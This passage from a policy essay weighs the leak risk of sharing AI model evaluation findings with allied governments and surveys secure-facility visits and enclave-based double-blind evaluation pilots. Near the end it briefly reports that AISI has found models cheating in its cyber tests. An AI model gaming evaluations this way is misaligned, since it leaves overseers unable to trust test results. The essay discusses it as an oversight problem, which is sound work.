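Assuming that leaks are independent gives a total risk close to the worst case for a single finding. With a 2% chance for each of the nine recipients, the total could be at most 18%, which it would reach if no two of them ever leaked the same finding. It would be 2% if all nine stored the finding on one shared system and only a break-in there could expose it. But such a break-in could expose every finding on the system at once, as Snowden's leak exposed many secrets of several countries.

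Assuming that all recipients are equally careful is more misleading. Suppose eight of the nine each have a 1% chance of leaking and the ninth has a 10% chance. The average is still 2%, and the chance that at least one leaks is still about 17%. Leaving out the ninth would cut that chance to about 8%. A government worried about leaks should therefore look at each ally's security before it limits how many allies it shares with.

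The table also covers only one finding. If the United States sent Britain 20 findings a year, each with a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. The calculation leaves out leaks from CAISI and the developer, which both have the finding before any ally does.

The percentage also doesn't measure the harm from a leak or the benefit of sharing. A leaked one-sentence warning about a model due out next week would embarrass the developer, while a leaked elicitation method could help attackers for years. After eight allies have received a finding, telling a ninth raises the chance of a leak by about 1.7 percentage points. That added risk is worth taking if the ninth country can repair its power stations in time, but not if it can do nothing with the information.

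### Testing without handing over the secrets

An ally that can test a model without taking anything sensitive away has less to leak. The simplest way to arrange this is to invite its evaluators to a secure facility, where they run their tests on the host's computers and take away only the results the host has cleared. The United States did something similar in October 1958, when it invited British observers to its nuclear tests. CAISI's agreements with developers already support testing in classified environments, though foreign visitors would need clearances that the host accepted. A visit protects the model's weights, but the visitors have to put their own test tasks on the host's computers, and the host can't control what they remember.

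Privacy-preserving evaluation is designed to let one side supply a model and the other supply a test without either being able to read what the other has supplied. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner while processing it. Outsiders can also verify which software the enclave is running.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement on such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for them. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons a model, dataset or benchmark might have to stay confidential during a test. The announcement reports no results.

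OpenMined had already tried the idea in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic, as *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes. Each side prepared a fake version of its secret, and a researcher used the fakes to write the test code, which both sides then read and approved. The actual model and questions were sent to the enclave encrypted, the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down and deleted the rest. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for secret material.

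The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computation took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing the test and agreeing to it. Governments would probably take much longer, so they should approve standard tests in advance, as Eisenhower's officials approved whole subjects for discussion.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports a 2026 pilot in which outside evaluators tested a proprietary Google model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an evaluation group, ran unpublished prompts from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran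 its own. Google and OpenMined both have an interest in promoting the method. Flash-Lite is also a small model from an older generation than Gemini 4 Argon, so Google risked much less than it would have with its newest model.

In the invented case, this would let Japan confirm the American finding for itself without receiving the logs or the elicitation method. The developer would load the model into an enclave, CAISI would add its method, Japan would add its own tasks, and each government would see only the score. A leak from Japan could reveal the score and Japan's tasks, but nothing about how CAISI obtained the result.

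The technology is not ready for that. Both pilots ran sets of questions, while a test like AISI's simulated network needs a model to work for hours across many machines, which would all need protection. Trask and colleagues warn that large groups of enclaves might reveal secrets through the timing of their messages. In their trial, the researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Evaluators who see only a score would also struggle to detect the kind of cheating AISI has found in its cyber tests. Someone would still have to read the logs, perhaps a small team from both countries working inside the developer's secure facility.
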